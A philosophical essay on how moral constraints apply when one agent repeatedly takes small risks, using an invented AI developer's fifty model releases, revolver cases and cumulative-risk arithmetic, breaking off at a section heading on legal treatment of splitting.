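# When One Agent's Many Small Risks Add Up to a Wrong

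## Why small permitted risks are a problem for moral constraints

A moral constraint is a prohibition on a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when the act would produce more good than harm. Constraints are easiest to apply when the agent knows what an act will do. But many ordinary acts, such as driving a car or running a factory, might kill someone, though they probably won't. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about what a constraint on killing implies for such acts. The problem gets harder when one agent takes a small risk many times.

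Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer releases fifty models over several years. Each release brings large benefits but also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills many people who never agreed to the risk. The developer's rule forbids any release with a chance of catastrophe above 1 in 100, whatever the benefits. Every release satisfies the rule, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is just under 5 in 100, which the rule would forbid for a single release.

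The developer may have done one serious wrong spread over fifty occasions, or it may have done fifty permissible things, with nothing further to condemn. Both descriptions may also be true. This is the hardest answer to make sense of, because it would mean that an agent can do something forbidden by doing only what is allowed.

### Constraints, absolutism and the imposition of risk

An everyday moral constraint forbids a nurse to slip an experimental drug into a patient's tea without asking, even if the data would help a hundred later patients. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* defines a constraint as ruling out an act solely because of how right or wrong it is (whether it respects other people as persons, for instance), regardless of the good it would produce.

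Moderate defenders of moral constraints let a constraint give way when enough is at stake, while absolutists hold that nobody may break certain constraints, whatever the benefit. An absolutist about promises would keep a lunch appointment rather than drive an injured stranger to hospital. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) attributes absolutism about promises to Kant, and an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent to Elizabeth Anscombe.

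Almost every moral theory is absolutist in a trivial sense, as Jackson and Smith (2006) point out in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, in a passage that Lee-Stronach quotes. Classical utilitarianism, for example, absolutely forbids doing less good than one could, but whether an act breaks that rule depends on what else the agent could have done. The absolutism of Kant or the Catholic tradition is distinctive because it forbids certain kinds of act regardless of the alternatives.

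Constraints are also usually agent-relative, meaning that they forbid each agent to commit the violation rather than requiring her to minimise violations by everyone. If you may not lie to a colleague, you may not do it even to stop two other colleagues from telling lies just as bad. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) gives the example of an enraged mob that might be calmed, and worse violations of rights prevented, by punishing someone known to be innocent. A person whose goal was the fewest violations overall would carry out the punishment, but a person who treats rights as limits on her own conduct would refuse. An obvious defence of any given release by the imagined developer is that a more careless rival will otherwise get there first. That defence appeals to minimising catastrophes across all developers, so it doesn't override an agent-relative constraint against causing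 one.

Risk imposition is exposing other people to a chance of harm they have not accepted. Someone who drives to the shops imposes a small risk on every pedestrian along the way. If people have a right not to be harmed, it seems to follow that they have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm. But Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, notes that such a right, if unqualified, would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, since so much of what people do carries risk for others.

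It also isn't obvious that a risk wrongs anybody if no harm results. Steigleder reports an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about workers who breathe a toxin that makes a quarter of them ill. Each worker either has the bodily traits that make the toxin harmful or lacks them. The 25 percent figure reflects the makeup of the group and our ignorance of which workers have those traits. The workers who stay well suffer no extra injury. Perry concludes that risks are not harms, but he still thinks that imposing them can infringe rights, because people have an interest in the security of their more basic interests. On a view like his, the developer could have wronged people even if all fifty releases cause no harm.

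Some absolutists apply their constraint only to intended harm and weigh harm that is merely foreseen against other considerations. The developer doesn't intend a catastrophe, so that constraint would not apply to it. Huemer argues that the restriction doesn't remove the problem of uncertainty in general, since one can intentionally harm a person who may or may not be innocent, and we must still ask how probable innocence has to be. But the developer's case needs a constraint against causing mass death, intended or not, and people who accept only the narrower one will think the case misdescribed from the start.

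### What is wrong on the facts and what is wrong on the evidence

Judith Thomson described a case in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. As Zimmerman (2006) recounts in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, Thomson claimed both that she ought not to have caused the death and that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. These claims sound contradictory. One way to reconcile them is to read the first as about what happened and the second as about what she had reason to expect.

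The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with a case by Frank Jackson in which the best choice given the facts differs from the best choice given the agent's evidence. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will very likely relieve the condition without completely curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The perfect cure is the best choice given the facts, but given her evidence she should plainly prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

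The debate about constraints and risk concerns what is wrong given the agent's evidence. It more or less has to, because if the facts already settle whether a particular release will cause a catastrophe, then relative to those facts the release is either harmless or disastrous, and there is no intermediate risk for a limit of 1 in 100 to apply to. Huemer therefore takes every probability in his argument to be relative to the evidence of the agent concerned. Evidence also differs from belief, so a developer that has seen alarming test results can't lower its risk by not worrying about them.

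A rule that depends on a numerical limit will be hardest to use when nobody can state the probability exactly. The evidence is often insufficient to give an exact figure, and Steigleder deliberately uses "risk" to include such cases.

### Three ways to extend a constraint to risk

Suppose a constraint forbids killing innocent people, and an act has probability *p* of killing one. Anyone who accepts the constraint needs a rule for values of *p* between 0 and 1. Huemer considers three such rules, and Lee-Stronach works with the same three under different names.

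The strictest rule forbids the act whenever *p* is above zero. Almost any act has some chance of killing someone, so the rule forbids nearly everything. This is the simplest form of the paralysis objection. In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, a later restatement for general readers, Huemer concludes that under such a rule no one may go near anyone else. An absolute rule against breaking promises has the same problem, because anything a person does might break a promise she has forgotten.

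At the other extreme, the constraint could apply only when *p* is exactly 1. It would then almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. Even a gunman aiming at a stranger could truthfully say that the gun might jam. An absolutist who adopts this rule keeps the constraint in name but makes every real decision by weighing harms against benefits.

That leaves a risk limit, which Huemer suggests may be the common-sense view. It fixes a probability *t* between 0 and 1. If *p* is above *t*, the act is wrong whatever its benefits; if *p* is below *t*, good enough consequences can justify it. But two acts can each fall just below *t* while the chance that at least one of them kills is above it. The rule then permits each act but forbids the pair. In Lee-Stronach's example, we secure society's future happiness by running a permissible risk each week of causing a child to live in torture.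 After enough weeks the cumulative risk passes *t*, so the rule forbids the whole series even though it permits each week's risk.

This is the sequencing objection, and it relies on a principle that most people would accept without much thought: if each of two independent acts is permissible, doing both is permissible. Philosophers call this agglomeration. The acts must be independent because two medicines that are each safe alone may be dangerous together. The developer's case is odd because the releases are stipulated not to interact, so the fiftieth is exactly as dangerous as it would have been without the other forty-nine.

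Huemer uses criminal trials to show how hard it is to avoid one difficulty without running into another. Anscombe's constraint forbids punishing the innocent, which raises the question of how sure of guilt a court must be. If it must be absolutely certain, it can never convict anyone. If it may convict on anything less, it will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials, and whoever sets up the system knows this in advance. Applying the constraint only when a defendant is certainly innocent would avoid both results, but it would let a court punish someone who was very probably innocent if the benefits were large enough. I doubt any defender of the constraint would think such a court respects it.

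### How the problem developed

Nozick asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm can be and still violate someone's rights. He considered a cutoff that falls as the harm gets worse, so that an act violates a person's rights if the probability of harm multiplied by its size reaches some fixed value. The natural candidate for that value is the size of the smallest harm that violates rights when it is certain, and in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates rights. If we price a death at $10 million (an invented figure) and set the value at one penny, any act with a one in a billion chance of killing a given person violates that person's rights, which is close to forbidding all risk. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled place for the line. He added that starting from a continuous scale of probabilities may guarantee that any line will look arbitrary,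 and that some other kind of consideration might determine where the line goes, though no one had yet developed a satisfactory theory of that kind.

Nozick also noticed that many acts can each be too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause fear, yet together present a significant probability of harm. There is a case for prohibiting the combination, but banning every act in it would be needlessly strict, since some of them could go ahead without ill consequence. Nozick was mainly worried about acts by different people, where someone has to decide which ones to allow and a society without a central authority has nobody entitled to do so. A single developer can't use that excuse, because it makes all fifty decisions itself and can add up their risks.

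The argument against risk limits developed over the following decades. Von Magnus (1983), in *Rights and risks*, discussed Alan Gewirth's attempt to derive a theory of acceptable risk from the individual's right not to be harmed. Huemer cites the article for an early version of the argument that a limit can permit acts singly and forbid them together. McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thought that Nozick's own argument could be answered, but he was convinced by a different argument that a view based on rights cannot handle risk satisfactorily because of its basic nature. Steigleder counts McKerlie among those who think the problem insoluble, and defends a solution in which people have a right not to be exposed to risks without sufficient reason and also, within limits, a right to impose some.

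Jackson and Smith applied the argument to absolutist theories in general, using a case about skiers who may or may not be threatening other people's lives on purpose. Huemer extended it to any theory on which one kind of reason outranks another no matter how much of the lesser good is at stake, including theories without prohibitions. Suppose that producing an artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of help for people whose lives are barely worth living, and that a donor has $20,000. Two struggling artists need $10,000 each, and each gift's chance of yielding a masterpiece is slightly below the threshold. If the donor considers each gift separately, the money should go to the poor, but if the donor considers both gifts together, their combined chance of yielding a masterpiece passes the threshold and the donor should make both.

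Huemer recommends giving up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with finite weight *W*, then a probability *p* of that violation counts with weight *p* × *W*, and no probability acts as a threshold. If the benefits of each release outweigh its risk, the benefits of fifty independent releases also outweigh their combined risk, so long as the benefits add up in the same way. But large enough benefits could then justify any violation, even one that is sure to happen. Someone who thinks some risks of mass death are too high for any benefit to justify will not regard this as a solution.

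The question is still open. Lee-Stronach argues that some absolutist rules give acceptable verdicts about risk, but only given unorthodox assumptions about how moral considerations combine. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, observes that many philosophers accept a right against being subjected to risk, but that attempts to spell it out still run into notorious puzzles. He proposes rethinking the nature of risk rather than the nature of rights.

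Anyone who has to judge a real series of risks can't wait for agreement on every question, but can take the questions in a sensible order. The first is the total risk, since there is little to argue about if the whole series stays under the limit. The second is the unit of assessment, which is whatever the limit applies to, such as a single release, a project, or a year's conduct. It is then possible to test whether the verdicts on the parts conflict with the verdict on the whole, and whether a rule that removes the conflict leaves the agent any permissible options. The last question is whether to judge the single act or the plan or policy behind it.

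## Working out the total risk of a series

To find the chance that at least one release in a series causes a catastrophe, it is easiest to start with the chance that none of them does. The imagined developer's releases each carry an invented risk of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, so the first is safe with probability 0.999. If it is safe, the second is also safe with probability 0.999, and the chance that both are safe is 0.999 × 0.999, or 0.998001. Each further release multiplies the figure by 0.999 again. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one catastrophe. With *p* for the risk of a single release and *n* for the number of releases, the cumulative risk is

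1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Understanding cumulative risk*, illustrate the formula with a drug that has a 1 in 3 chance of harming the patient each time she takes it. Over three doses, her chance of escaping harm is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27, so her chance of being harmed at least once is 19/27, or about 70%. Adding the three risks of 1/3 would make harm certain, but some patients will take all three doses and stay well.

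The cumulative risk is 0.9955% after ten releases, just under the developer's 1% limit for a single release, and 1.0945% after eleven. It reaches about 3.9% after forty releases and about 4.9% after all fifty. If the limit applied to the whole series, the developer would have to stop after ten releases.

With risks this small, multiplying *p* by *n* works nearly as well, giving 1% for ten releases and 5% for fifty. Small differences in *p* matter much more than the error this introduces. McCloy and colleagues compare two blood-pressure drugs whose yearly risks of a side effect, 1% and 3%, look about equally harmless. Over ten years the risks grow to 10% and 26%. Similarly, if the developer's figure were 0.3% rather than 0.1%, every release would still pass the rule comfortably, but the total risk for fifty would be nearly 14%.

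The formula holds if each release has the same risk *p*, given that no earlier release has caused a catastrophe. Independent risks of equal size meet this condition. Some series that a catastrophe would end also meet it, because the formula doesn't depend on what would happen afterwards. For example, if someone plays Russian roulette with two bullets in six chambers and spins the cylinder before each of three shots, his chance of dying is 19 in 27. This is the same as the patient's chance of suffering harm, even though a fatal shot would end the series.

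### Shared flaws and changing risks

If the risk differs from one release to the next, the total risk is still 1 minus the product of the chances that each release is safe, given that all the earlier ones were. The result can be far from what the simple formula gives.

Suppose all the developer's models share one basic design, and there is a 0.1% chance that the design has a hidden flaw. If the flaw exists, the first release will cause a catastrophe; otherwise, no release will. Once the first release has gone safely, the others carry no risk, so the total risk is 0.1% however many models the developer releases. Someone who considered any one of these releases in isolation before the series began would also put its risk at 0.1%. Adding up these figures for fifty releases would give 5%, which is fifty times too high.

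A shared flaw might also cause harm only some of the time. Say the design has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed design has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe at each release. The first release again carries a risk of 0.1%, but now the total risk grows with each further release. It can never pass 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the design has no flaw.

Risk can also fall as a developer learns. If it halves with each release, the risks are 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and so on, and their total never exceeds 0.2%. Risk may instead rise as models become more capable. If it grows by a tenth with each release, the total passes 1% at the eighth release rather than the eleventh. The first 25 releases each stay under the developer's limit, but together they carry a risk of 9.4%.

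| How the risk behaves (all figures invented) | Total after 1 release | After 10 | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk each time | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Shared flaw, certain to show at the first release | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Shared flaw, shows 1 time in 10 | 0.1% | 0.65% | 0.93% |
| Halves with each release | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Grows by a tenth with each release | 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.4% |

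Even if we know only the individual risk of each release, we can set bounds on the total risk. It can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of all the risks. For fifty releases at 0.1% each, the total is between 0.1% and 5%. The developer's limit of 1% lies inside that range, so we can't tell from the individual risks alone whether the series stays under it. The developer also has to explain how the releases are connected.

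### What a safe record shows

If the risk of disaster really is 0.1% for each release, the total risk of a series of fifty is 4.9% before it begins. After forty safe releases, the risk of the remaining ten is 0.9955%. Which figure a risk limit should apply to depends on the unit of assessment.

The safe releases also lower the estimated risk of the next one if the developer was unsure whether the design had a flaw. With the flaw that shows 1 time in 10, ten safe releases cut the probability that the flaw exists from 1% to about 0.35%, and the risk of the next release from 0.1% to about 0.035%. If the developer instead knew that each release carried an independent risk of 0.1%, the safe releases don't change the risk of the next one, just as a run of throws without a six doesn't change the chance of a six on the next throw.

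Forty safe releases are weak evidence that the risk was as low as the developer claimed. A run of forty will be safe 96% of the time if the true risk is 0.1% per release, and 67% of the time if it is 1%. Someone who first thought these two figures equally likely should be only about 59% confident in the lower one after the run. The developer would need about 3,000 safe releases to rule out a risk of 0.1% from the safety record alone, by the common statistical standard of 1 in 20. And if each model is more capable than the last, the record comes from systems unlike the one the developer is about to release.

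People can easily take too much comfort from such a record. A couple who have had unprotected sex several times without a pregnancy have some evidence that one of them is infertile. But young adults tend to overestimate how likely they are to be infertile and underestimate the cumulative risk of pregnancy, according to a conference abstract on perceptions of pregnancy risk (Ela, 2017).

### Risk to someone and risk to a given person

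A cumulative risk doesn't specify who would be harmed. Suppose a clinic gives 1,000 patients one treatment each, and each treatment has an independent 0.1% chance of killing the patient. The chance that at least one patient dies is about 63%, but each patient's own risk is still 0.1%.

The total risk of a disaster in the series equals the risk to each person when the same people face the danger every time and any disaster would kill all of them. If a catastrophic release would kill everyone, each person's risk over fifty releases is 4.9%, the same as the total risk for the series. If it would kill one person in ten, chosen at random, each person's risk is about 0.49%. Some replies to the sequencing objection rely on the risk to each person, so it helps to calculate both figures.

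### How people judge repeated risks

In 1978 most American motorists didn't wear seat belts, though most knew that belts reduce injuries. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that people were thinking about one trip at a time. They estimated that 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. If accidents are random and independent, the formula gives about a 1% lifetime chance of a fatal accident and about a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

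They tested both ways of presenting the risk on 79 people, most of them students, who had answered a newspaper advertisement. One group read the figures for a single trip, and the other read the figures for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. Only 10% of the single-trip group thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

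The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the figures, because the single-trip group also read a statement that belts were unnecessary, and the lifetime group read one that belts were important. Participants reported their intentions just after reading, and Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that the new attitudes might not last or lead anyone to buckle up. Every safe trip without a belt rewards the driver for not wearing one.

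Another of their experiments better supports the idea that people disregard risks close to zero. Players of a farm-management game could insure against five hazards, all with the same expected loss (the probability of the loss multiplied by its size). Only 33% insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing the farm, but 73% insured against a 1 in 4 chance of a small loss. If people decide what to worry about in this way, they may never consider a risk of 0.1% per release, however many releases the developer plans.

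The seat-belt participants were given the lifetime totals, but Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990), in *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises*, asked people to judge for themselves the chance of avoiding pregnancy over time with various contraceptives. McCloy and colleagues report that only half the participants realised that this chance keeps falling. The others thought it would stay the same, rise, or go up and down. Those who expected a fall often underestimated how fast it would be, and they failed to notice how much a small difference in short-term risk matters over a long period.

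Doyle followed this up in 1997 with four studies, which McCloy and colleagues also review. He used the contraceptive problems and added similar ones about natural disasters, such as a house with a 0.5% chance of damage each year. Half the participants failed to see that the chance of avoiding pregnancy falls with time, matching the earlier result, and a quarter made the same mistake about avoiding a disaster. Participants did somewhat better when Doyle asked for the chance of at least one pregnancy or disaster. Even then, 28% failed to see that the chance of pregnancy rises with time, 16% failed to see that the chance of a disaster does, and nobody used the correct method.

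The most popular method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which led some participants to probabilities above 100%. For small risks, this method is only slightly off. At 0.5% a year, the house has a 22% chance of damage over fifty years, and multiplication gives 25%. Participants who thought the fifty-year risk was still 0.5% underestimated it by a factor of more than forty.

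People don't all err in the same direction, either. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* studied a website that showed visitors their chance of meeting someone with COVID-19 at events of different sizes. It found that visitors underestimated this chance by only 2.49 percentage points on average, but that individual errors were large in both directions. A slight majority guessed too low, and many guessed too high. *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk* (Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues, 2005) suggests that motives play a part as well as faulty reasoning. A developer that wants to release its next model has a motive to underestimate the risk.

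Just telling people the total risk may not help much. In *Narrative visualizations*, Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,592 Americans the day before Thanksgiving in 2020 and analysed responses from the 532 who planned to eat with people from outside their home. Some saw only a bar chart of the risk at a ten-person dinner, while others saw a step-by-step explanation of the figure, a personal story about COVID-19, or the chart with part of the story. The people who saw only the chart became less worried, even though their estimates of the risk went up. About four weeks later, the groups didn't differ detectably in worry or holiday plans.

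Fansher and colleagues suspect that people discount a surprising total if they can't see where it comes from, though they note that researchers dispute how robust such backfire effects are. It would still be sensible for a developer's risk report to show the calculation along with the answer. McCloy and colleagues also found that people's estimates improved when the problem's wording let them focus on the relevant cases. It made no reliable difference whether the numbers were percentages or frequencies such as 80 people out of 100.

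### Mistakes to look for in a risk report

A developer's risk report can contain the same mistakes, and they may be harder to spot there because each figure is correct on its own.

- The report gives the risk of each release but never the number of releases planned. Readers are then likely to take 0.1% as the risk of the whole series, much as some of Doyle's participants kept the yearly figure for every period.

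- The overall rating is lower than the rating of the worst part, for example "moderate" for a programme with one high risk and four low ones. In Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, people often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two events alone, as if they were averaging. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never lower than the chance of the likeliest one.

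- Every release is "very likely safe", so the summary describes the whole programme as very likely safe too. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability of the least likely event. Fifty releases that are each 99.9% safe are only 95.1% likely to all go well.

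- The report lists many ways a catastrophe could happen, each with its own small probability, and doesn't combine them. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, describe earlier experiments in which such lists made a risk seem smaller. People who learn that a flea bite has a 58% chance of causing an infection think infection less likely if they also read that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea, 8% from another, and so on. A long list may show that the developer has been thorough, but it can also make the danger look smaller than a single total would.

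- The report adds up risks that are too large or too closely connected for addition to work. Fansher and colleagues' materials put the risk at a dinner for ten at 40%, on the assumption that 4% of people were infected. That is the plain sum. If the infections are independent, the chance that at least one diner is infected is 33.5%, and it is lower still if guests from the same household tend to catch the virus together.

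- The report lowers the risk of the next release because the earlier ones were safe, but doesn't identify any shared uncertainty that those releases helped to resolve. The developer should be able to name the possible flaw and estimate how likely it was to have shown itself by now.

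## Deciding which acts count as one

We can't use a risk limit until we decide what to apply it to. An example in Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) shows how much depends on this choice. Firing a six-chamber revolver at Mary is impermissible even if you first remove two of its six bullets, since she would still have a 66.7% chance of dying (assuming that any bullet would kill her). Now suppose you put one bullet in each of six revolvers and fire them at her one after another. The chance that at least one goes off is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or 66.5%. Tenenbaum thinks it obvious that this is no more permissible than firing the single gun.

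A 1 in 6 chance of killing someone would break any sensible limit, which rules out even one of these shots. But Tenenbaum also has a larger version with 220 guns, each holding one bullet in 200 chambers. Each shot carries a risk of only 0.5%, but the total risk is 66.8%. If you applied the imagined developer's 1% limit to each shot separately, all 220 would be allowed.

Counting too many acts as one causes the opposite problem. Suppose an ambulance driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian on each emergency run and makes 2,000 runs a year (both figures are invented). Her risk for the year is about 2%. A 1% limit on a year's driving would forbid her job, though no single run comes near that limit and many of them save lives. If the unit is wide enough, even a drive to buy milk could put her over the limit.

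People therefore have a motive to describe a risk in small pieces if they want to run it and in large ones if they want to stop it. Lee-Stronach notes that defenders of fixed limits could treat one level of description as the right one and refuse to compare verdicts across levels. They would then have to justify choosing that level, and avoiding the contradiction is a weak justification.

### Theories of what an act is

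The philosophy of action seems likely to help here. In the 1950s, Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm, and by doing so works a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. She asked whether he has done four things or one.

Anscombe and Donald Davidson answered that he has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) states their thesis as a rule: if a person does one thing by doing another, the two are the same act. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and, without meaning to, alerts a burglar. These are one act, intentional under the first three descriptions but not the fourth. We can describe an act so that the description includes more and more of its effects, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect, but the act itself stays the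 same. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies", as the newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Action* reports.

Alvin Goldman argues in *Action and Crime* that these are different acts. He relies on the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Ned plays the piano, which sends Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. His playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly, so the playing and the putting to sleep can't be the same act. Goldman arranges such acts in a tree, with the movement of Ned's hands at the root, the playing above it, and putting Dolly to sleep and waking Molly as two branches above that. He answers the complaint that this makes even lazy people absurdly busy by saying that busyness depends on effort and has little to do with the number of acts.

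A third group, including Judith Thomson, treats a complex act as a whole with parts. On this view, a killing consists of the killer's movement and what follows from it, up to the victim's death. This oddly implies that a queen who poisons someone and dies before he does is still killing him after her own death. The Anscombe-Davidson view also has an odd implication, that a victim can die several hours after his killer has killed him.

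None of these theories settles how to treat the revolvers. They are mainly about one movement and its effects, but the gunman makes six movements, and neither Davidson nor Goldman gives a reason to merge them. The third view allows for a single act with six shots as its parts, but we would still need a reason to include those six and leave out yesterday's shot at a tin can. Goldman and Carl Ginet disagree about a closer parallel, a pianist who plays a C-major chord by playing C, E and G together. Ginet thinks playing the chord and playing the three notes are one act. Goldman suspects that the notes make up the chord without being identical to it, as a lump of marble makes up a statue. A series of shots may relate to the single shots in either way, and Mary has the same reason to object in both cases.

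Goldman's theory could even help someone split a single movement into several acts. Suppose one release carries a 0.6% risk of catastrophe through criminal misuse and a separate 0.6% risk through malfunction (invented figures). On his view, arming criminals and putting a faulty system into service are different acts, although the developer does both by pressing one button. Each act falls under the 1% limit, while the release as a whole carries a risk of about 1.2%. Goldman could resist this with a suggestion he cites from Holly Smith, that an act low on the tree can inherit wrongness from the acts above it, as uttering a sentence is wrong when it amounts to telling a lie. The risks from both branches would then count toward whether pressing the button is wrong. But this is a moral principle that we would have to add to the theory of acts.

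Goldman's legal examples suggest that the right count depends on why we are counting. Courts date a killing from the trigger pull when they ask whether the killer intended death at the time of the killing, but from the victim's death when they apply a time limit on prosecution. We count acts for a risk limit to protect people from the agent and to hold the agent responsible for the danger it creates.

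### Six reasons for joining acts

The six shots at Mary all serve one intention, which is probably what first makes them look like one act. Michael Bratman's work on planning shows that very different acts can belong together in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Veronica, who mops the kitchen intending to feed her flamingo afterwards. Mopping doesn't help feed the flamingo, but mopping and feeding are both steps in her plan.

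But a test that requires a shared intention is too easy to escape. A gunman who decided separately before each shot would have six intentions, and Mary would be no safer. Agents would benefit from not thinking ahead. The test also misses dangers that an agent foresees but doesn't plan. Tenenbaum imagines an office worker who brings his dog to work, knowing that one colleague is allergic to dogs but not which one. The colleague would be harmed only if she got stuck in a lift with the dog, so an occasional ride is a trivial risk. Then the worker becomes the lift operator and rides all day with the dog beside him. He has no plan that involves the colleague, but he knows how many rides he will make. Tenenbaum argues that the worker can't choose to ignore this, any more than a driver can choose to ignore children who might be in the way.

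A single decision is easier to check than an intention because companies keep minutes. If a board approves fifty releases at one meeting, its members had the whole programme in front of them and can fairly be held responsible for the total risk. But the board could also approve the releases at fifty separate meetings, and then no single decision would cover them all. Minutes can show who could have considered a total, but not which risks belong in it. If the board approves a new model, a car park and a staff party on the same afternoon, the shared vote is no reason to add their risks together.

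An agent's risks should be added together even when they fall on different people. If six people each face one revolver, each has a 1 in 6 chance of dying, far lower than Mary's 66.5%. Someone who thinks of constraints as protecting individuals might therefore add together only the risks to the same person. But the chance that someone dies is still 66.5%, and the expected number of deaths rises from about two-thirds to one. Tenenbaum makes a similar point with a single act. Suppose that if you drive to a shop for running shoes, your car will release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. You plainly may not drive there, even though the chance that the virus kills any given person is only about 1 in 7 billion. Repeated danger to the same person does, however, give her a stronger complaint.

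The case for joining acts is stronger when they share a benefit that arrives only at the end. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with a 0.5% risk of killing someone, and is useless until all ten are complete. If its manager cites the value of the finished project at every stage but counts only that stage's risk, he uses the same benefit ten times to justify ten different risks. Tenenbaum gives the example of war. There is little point in going to war to shoot at the enemy now and then, so if the whole campaign would endanger civilians too much, that counts against each part of it. Many dangerous series don't share a benefit in this way. If the gunman gets a separate thrill from every shot, the benefit of each shot doesn't depend on the others. A benefit as vague as "progress" would also join nearly everything a company does.

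Causal dependence joins acts when one makes another possible, more likely or more dangerous, as with the two medicines that are safe only when taken separately. Because dependence is a matter of fact, it is harder to manipulate than a description of someone's aims. But the revolvers don't affect each other, and they are the case that most needs joining. Dependence can even lower the total risk, as with the shared design flaw that was certain to appear at the first release. It affects how we calculate the total, but independent risks have a total too.

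Closeness in time is the weakest reason for counting acts as one. If Mary has to face all six guns, her total risk is 66.5% whether the shots come within a minute or once a year for six years, even though the first looks like one attack and the second like six. A gap matters when it gives the agent a chance to do something useful, such as learn that the danger is greater than it seemed, repair a fault, or stop. In the lift case, the worker who rarely brings his dog could call an accident a tragic coincidence, but the operator who brings his every day could not. Tenenbaum's contrast depends on the number of rides and on what the operator should have expected, so spacing the rides an hour apart wouldn't excuse him.

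None of the six features is necessary, because we can remove each of them from the revolver case and the shots still belong together. That leaves only a single agent who could foresee the total danger and could have limited it, which can't be sufficient, since it also describes the ambulance driver. Tenenbaum thinks that some series amount to a new kind of act and others do not. Firing six nearly empty guns at Mary is the same kind of act as firing one nearly full gun. But running a criminal justice system is a different kind of act from punishing someone who is almost certainly innocent, even though courts will convict some innocent people. He points out that the aims of a war differ from the aims of each battle in it, but he gives no general rule for sorting the cases.

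### Whose acts, and over what period

Because the constraint is agent-relative, each agent answers for its own risks. This leaves open how much of the agent's life to count. The constraint could cover all of it, so that the risks from everything the agent has done and will do go into one total. Or it could be moment-relative and cover only what the agent does now.

A standard case in favour of the second view involves a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he now kills a bystander. If his duty were to minimise his own lifetime killings, he would have to kill the bystander. Many defenders of constraints think he may not. But a strictly moment-relative limit would also assess each shot from the 220 guns separately, and so would never forbid the series.

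We can separate the two problems by distinguishing adding up violations from trading them. The gunman can be required to count his earlier and later shots without being permitted to kill one person now to kill fewer later. Likewise, a developer could be over its limit because of releases it plans for next year and still have no right to cause one catastrophe to avoid two.

We still have to decide whether past risks belong in the total. After five of the six revolvers have failed to go off, Mary faces only the 1 in 6 risk from the last one, and nothing the gunman does next can change the risks he has already imposed. If the limit covered a whole life, it might be wrong for a woman to drive at all at sixty because she drove recklessly at twenty, even though she hurt no one. It seems better to count past risks when judging how an agent has behaved, but only future risks when deciding what it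 may do next.

But an agent that looks only as far as its current plan can exploit this. The imagined developer could plan ten releases, finish them, and then plan ten more. After five such programmes, it would have made all fifty releases, with each programme just under the limit. To close the loophole, the developer has to count the programmes it can already expect to start, and its own history is good evidence of what those will be.

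Groups raise a further difficulty. If three friends agree to fire two revolvers each at Mary, they are carrying out one attack, and each takes part in imposing a 66.5% risk. If three strangers do the same without knowing of each other, each has imposed a risk of 30.6%. Mary is in just as much danger, and a public authority would have good reason to step in, but no single agent has imposed the full risk.

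Philosophers disagree about what the agreement between the friends adds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bratman's view that shared action consists of individual intentions and plans that fit together, and Margaret Gilbert's objection that this leaves out what the participants owe one another. Philip Pettit goes further and argues that a group can be an agent distinct from its members. He points to groups that reason collectively and whose members therefore act in ways that wouldn't make sense from their individual points of view.

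Pettit holds that a company can remain the same agent while its entire staff changes. If a company were only its present members acting together, it could stop its earlier releases from counting against it by replacing the people who approved them. Company law generally fits Pettit's view, since a company keeps its debts and legal duties when its directors resign or its shareholders sell. This also matters morally, because a developer could otherwise restart its count by creating a new subsidiary for every release.

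New owners have some claim to a fresh start if they scrap the old plans and change how the company makes decisions. If they keep the release schedule and the people and procedures behind it, they also take over the remaining risk, though not necessarily the blame for what their predecessors did.

### How the law treats splitting

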